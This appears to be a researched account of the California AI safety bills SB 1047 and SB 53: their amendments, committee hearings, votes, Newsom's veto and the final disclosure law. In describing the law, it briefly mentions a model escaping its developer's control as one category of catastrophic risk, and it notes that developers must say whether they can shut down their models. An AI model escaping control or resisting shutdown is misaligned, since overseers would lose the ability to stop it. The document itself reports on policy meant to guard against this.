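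After the hearing, Wicks told the Los Angeles Times that many lawmakers were looking for a regulatory environment that allowed "guardrails to exist while not stifling innovation and the economic growth" that came with AI. This appears to be her only reported comment on the matter outside the hearing. It shows sympathy for both sides' concerns, but she did not discuss any particular amendment or say she had asked for one.

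### The floor vote and Newsom's veto

The amendments changed Anthropic's position more than they changed the wider opposition. In the August 21 letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Anthropic described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It valued the requirement that companies adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, and thought a company like itself could manage the burden. It also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had waited too long to remove unnecessary burdens.

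In 2024, Anthropic described the protocols required by SB 1047 as flexible policies whose details were up to the companies. It judged the bill more harshly when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, writing that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the previous attempt.

On the day of the Appropriations vote, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed to be "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. The Chamber of Commerce continued its campaign against the bill. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) promoted an Encina Advisors analysis predicting that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close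 or leave the state.

*Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reports that OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the week before the floor vote, arguing for federal rules instead. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco Mayor London Breed also opposed it, while Elon Musk unexpectedly supported it.

The Assembly last amended SB 1047 on August 22, leaving the official summary at the start of the bill unchanged, and passed the bill on August 28. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the vote as 49–15, but FastDemocracy's bill history records 48–16. Both counts total 64, so one member may have switched from aye to no after the announcement. Wicks, Bauer-Kahan and Ash Kalra all voted aye. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30–9 on August 29.

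Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, reported that he raised concerns about which models it covered. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The August amendments had left the main computing and cost thresholds in place.

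## SB 53 in the Assembly, 2025

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state on regulating frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, months before the group reported. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described a bill with only two main parts, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, both of which had drawn little opposition the year before. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

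The working group published its final report on June 17, and on July 8 Wiener added many of its recommendations to the bill through author's amendments. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that he may have taken the report's emphasis on transparency as approval to proceed.

### Disclosure instead of liability

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risks, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," Wiener told the Privacy Committee in July, according to the CalMatters transcript.

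The final law keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the test based on training cost. A developer above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, responds to incidents and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller developers above the computing threshold need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

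SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

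The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a developer with a weak one can comply by publishing and following it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework.

Several of these ideas came from the working group. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had known more about the dangers of their products than the public did. It recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. SB 53 lets members of the public submit reports. The group also pointed out that a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported it would be unprotected. It also recommended independent evaluation, which became the most disputed part of the bill.

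### Kalra's committee votes before the main provisions arrive

Ash Kalra's Judiciary Committee heard SB 53 on July 1, a week before Wiener added the disclosure rules. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) lists the bill under its old subject, "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025) records that the committee passed it 12–0 and sent it to the Privacy Committee. Kalra, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and all three Republicans voted aye. The motion was "do pass", with no mention of amendments.

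Kalra's vote therefore shows support for CalCompute and whistleblower protections, but not for the publication duties, audits or penalties that came later. Wiener said on July 16 that he had discussed audits "last night in Judiciary Committee", but he was probably referring to a discussion of another bill, because the committee had approved SB 53 two weeks earlier.

### Bauer-Kahan's committee adds audits

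The July 8 version of SB 53 required developers to assess themselves. In its July 16 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this insufficient. Staff wrote that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams, and that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without independent oversight.

Their main amendment required large developers to undergo annual audits by independent auditors, starting in 2030. Auditors would check whether a company had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. Staff acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed and chose the late date to give the market time to grow. They argued that government should help create one if commercial demand did not.

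Staff drew much of their argument from the working group's case for outside evaluation, but the group had mostly discussed assessing the risks of models. Staff extended this to auditing companies' compliance. Bauer-Kahan had her own interest in AI audits, and staff listed two of her bills that year, AB 1018 and AB 1405, among other proposals for them. The committee is therefore the most likely source of the requirement, although Wiener agreed to it.

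Other amendments also made the bill stricter. The July 8 text gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Attorney General. Staff compared this with the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill awaiting the governor's decision, and asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond to an emergency. The amendments kept the 15-day deadline but added a duty to alert the police or another suitable agency within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

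Developers would also have to disclose the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous and whether a model had reached them. They would have to state whether they could shut down the copies they controlled, though the bill did not require them to have that ability. The marked-up text also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, a change staff did not discuss in their explanation of the amendments.

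One amendment narrowed the bill, which had applied to any developer above the computing threshold. To spare startups, staff added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue, a figure they took from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on July 7. They justified the change by citing the working group's doubts about relying on computing power alone. However, the group's report also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small developers such as China's DeepSeek could build influential and potentially risky models.

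The amendments also replaced an unspecified penalty with several tiers based on the danger and on whether the developer knew it was breaking the law. A developer would have 30 days to fix the least serious violations before facing a penalty.

### The July 16 hearing

Wiener accepted the amendments and said he was still consulting companies, researchers and the governor's administration. Steve Newman, who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, testified in support. He said he had never seen a technology so poorly understood by the people building it, and that the reporting rules would supply missing information. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, spoke about CalCompute, saying Stanford had only 300 of the specialised chips used for AI, while Microsoft had 1.8 million.

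Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce asked for narrower definitions, less detailed disclosures and a chance to correct violations before being penalised. She said a company's size was a poor guide to the risk its models posed. She added that the Chamber was "heavily concerned" about the audits because no one understood the technology better than its developers.

Daylami also corrected the committee's staff, who had written that the RAISE Act required independent audits. She said the version that passed did not. The committee's September analysis no longer included the claim.

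Robert Boykin of TechNet objected that the bill would cover all of a company's models, including low-risk ones, once the company crossed the computing threshold. A representative of the Chamber of Progress said the group loved CalCompute but opposed the rest of the bill.

Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, supported SB 53 but urged Wiener to work with its opponents and make sure Newsom could accept it. She complained that members had about a week to digest the material, including a 53-page analysis she thought was a record. Alexandra Macedo, a Republican who had voted for the bill in Judiciary, said she would not vote that day but hoped to support it on the floor.

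Bauer-Kahan asked Daylami to confirm that the Chamber had not opposed the Senate version. Daylami said it had taken no position. Bauer-Kahan then explained why she thought SB 53 differed from SB 1047. She said companies often told her that they knew their products best, and under this bill "they will be defining their own safety protocols", which they would then have to publish and follow.

She singled out the 24-hour reporting rule as an important amendment and said CalCompute would make AI safer by increasing competition. She also supported the whistleblower protections because a dangerous development might not yet involve anything illegal. She did not mention the audits in her closing remarks. She said New York had already passed a similar law, though its governor had not yet signed the bill.

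The committee passed the bill 10–0. The roll call published by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records Bauer-Kahan voting aye.

### Wicks's committee considers the cost

SB 53 created no new regulator, so it was likely to cost the state less than SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, including the cost of eight employees. The department said it could not carry out the bill without extra money. The Government Operations Agency estimated that planning CalCompute would cost $2.5 million. Staff could not estimate what the University of California might have to spend if it hosted CalCompute.

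The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense Calendar* (2025) lists SB 53 for August 20. At the suspense hearing on August 29, Buffy Wicks again stressed the budget, saying that the state still faced "an enormous amount of budget constraints" and that the committee had kept this in mind while reviewing all 261 bills, according to the CalMatters transcript.

Her committee passed SB 53, which went to the Assembly floor. That day it also passed a bill on companion chatbots unchanged and held one to create an AI program at the Department of Justice. It passed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, on automated decisions by employers, only after removing an appeals process and narrowing employers' duties.

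### The September rewrite

On September 5, Wiener amended SB 53 substantially on the floor. The table shows how the main provisions changed over the summer.

| Provision | July 8, author's amendments | July 17, after Privacy | September 5, on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties; basic duties for smaller frontier developers |
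| Incident reports | Attorney General, within 15 days | Same, plus an alert within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Same deadlines, but the 15-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | Unspecified | $10,000 to $10 million, by tier | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services |
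| Updating the definition of a large developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the Legislature |

It is unclear exactly when the audits were removed. They were still in the text that Wicks's staff analysed for August 20, but not in the September 5 version. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributed their removal to "recent amendments", a phrase it also used for the changes printed late the previous week, which suggests that they were removed on the floor. But Wiener did not mention audits when he listed the recent changes at the September hearing, so they may have been removed earlier, when the bill left Appropriations. Neither account shows that Wicks asked for their removal.

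The higher revenue threshold is easier to date. Wiener included it in his list, and the Chamber's letter linked it to the September 5 version.

Committee staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed to address opposition concerns, and many of the changes match what industry groups had requested in July. Besides removing the audits, the changes narrowed the definitions and made the disclosures less detailed. The bill no longer covered models below the computing threshold, which addressed TechNet's objection. False statements no longer broke the law if they were reasonable and made in good faith. The bill also barred local governments from making their own rules for frontier models.

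But the opponents did not get everything they wanted. The Chamber still objected to the threshold based on company size, which the floor amendments had raised but not removed. It also complained that the bill gave companies no right to fix violations, so the new penalty system had evidently dropped the 30-day grace period. Small developers gained new reporting duties, and large ones now had to review their frameworks every year.

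Newsom's office also influenced the final text. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, told the committee that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Wiener said he had worked intensively with the administration after the July hearing. Neither said who had requested each change.

### The second Privacy hearing and the final votes

SB 53 went back to Bauer-Kahan's committee on September 11 under Assembly rules because the floor amendments were so extensive. Her staff described the new enforcement provisions as much more lenient than SB 1047's. They noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and that contractors, including outside testers, had lost their whistleblower protection. They proposed no further amendments.

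Bauer-Kahan did not discuss the loss of the audits in public. According to the CalMatters transcript, she spoke again about whistleblowers and CalCompute. Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, had asked whether malicious people would obey the law. Bauer-Kahan agreed that such people would not identify themselves, but said the whistleblower protections would let well-meaning employees come forward and help keep communities safe. She called CalCompute "the one piece that we should all agree on".

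Anthropic supported the bill, arguing in its letter to the committee that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The Chamber and TechNet still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, but Daylami thanked him for his work and kept her testimony brief.

The committee passed the bill 12–1. Its roll call shows that Bauer-Kahan and Wicks voted aye, as did Dixon, while Macedo voted no.

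The Assembly passed SB 53 the next day. A Senate floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists a provisional vote of 45–7, but FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 ayes, including Kalra's. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill became law on September 29, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

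MultiState (2025) described SB 53 as "largely a transparency law". It had counted only a dozen AI safety bills in nine states that year, out of 1,102 AI-related bills.

### The position in 2026

All three chairs kept their posts into 2026. CalMatters transcripts show Kalra presiding over Judiciary on June 9, Bauer-Kahan over Privacy on June 23 and Wicks over Appropriations on August 13.

Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish annual summaries of whistleblower reports. By that date, the Department of Technology must also give the Legislature its first advice on whether to change which developers and models the law covers, but it cannot make those changes itself.
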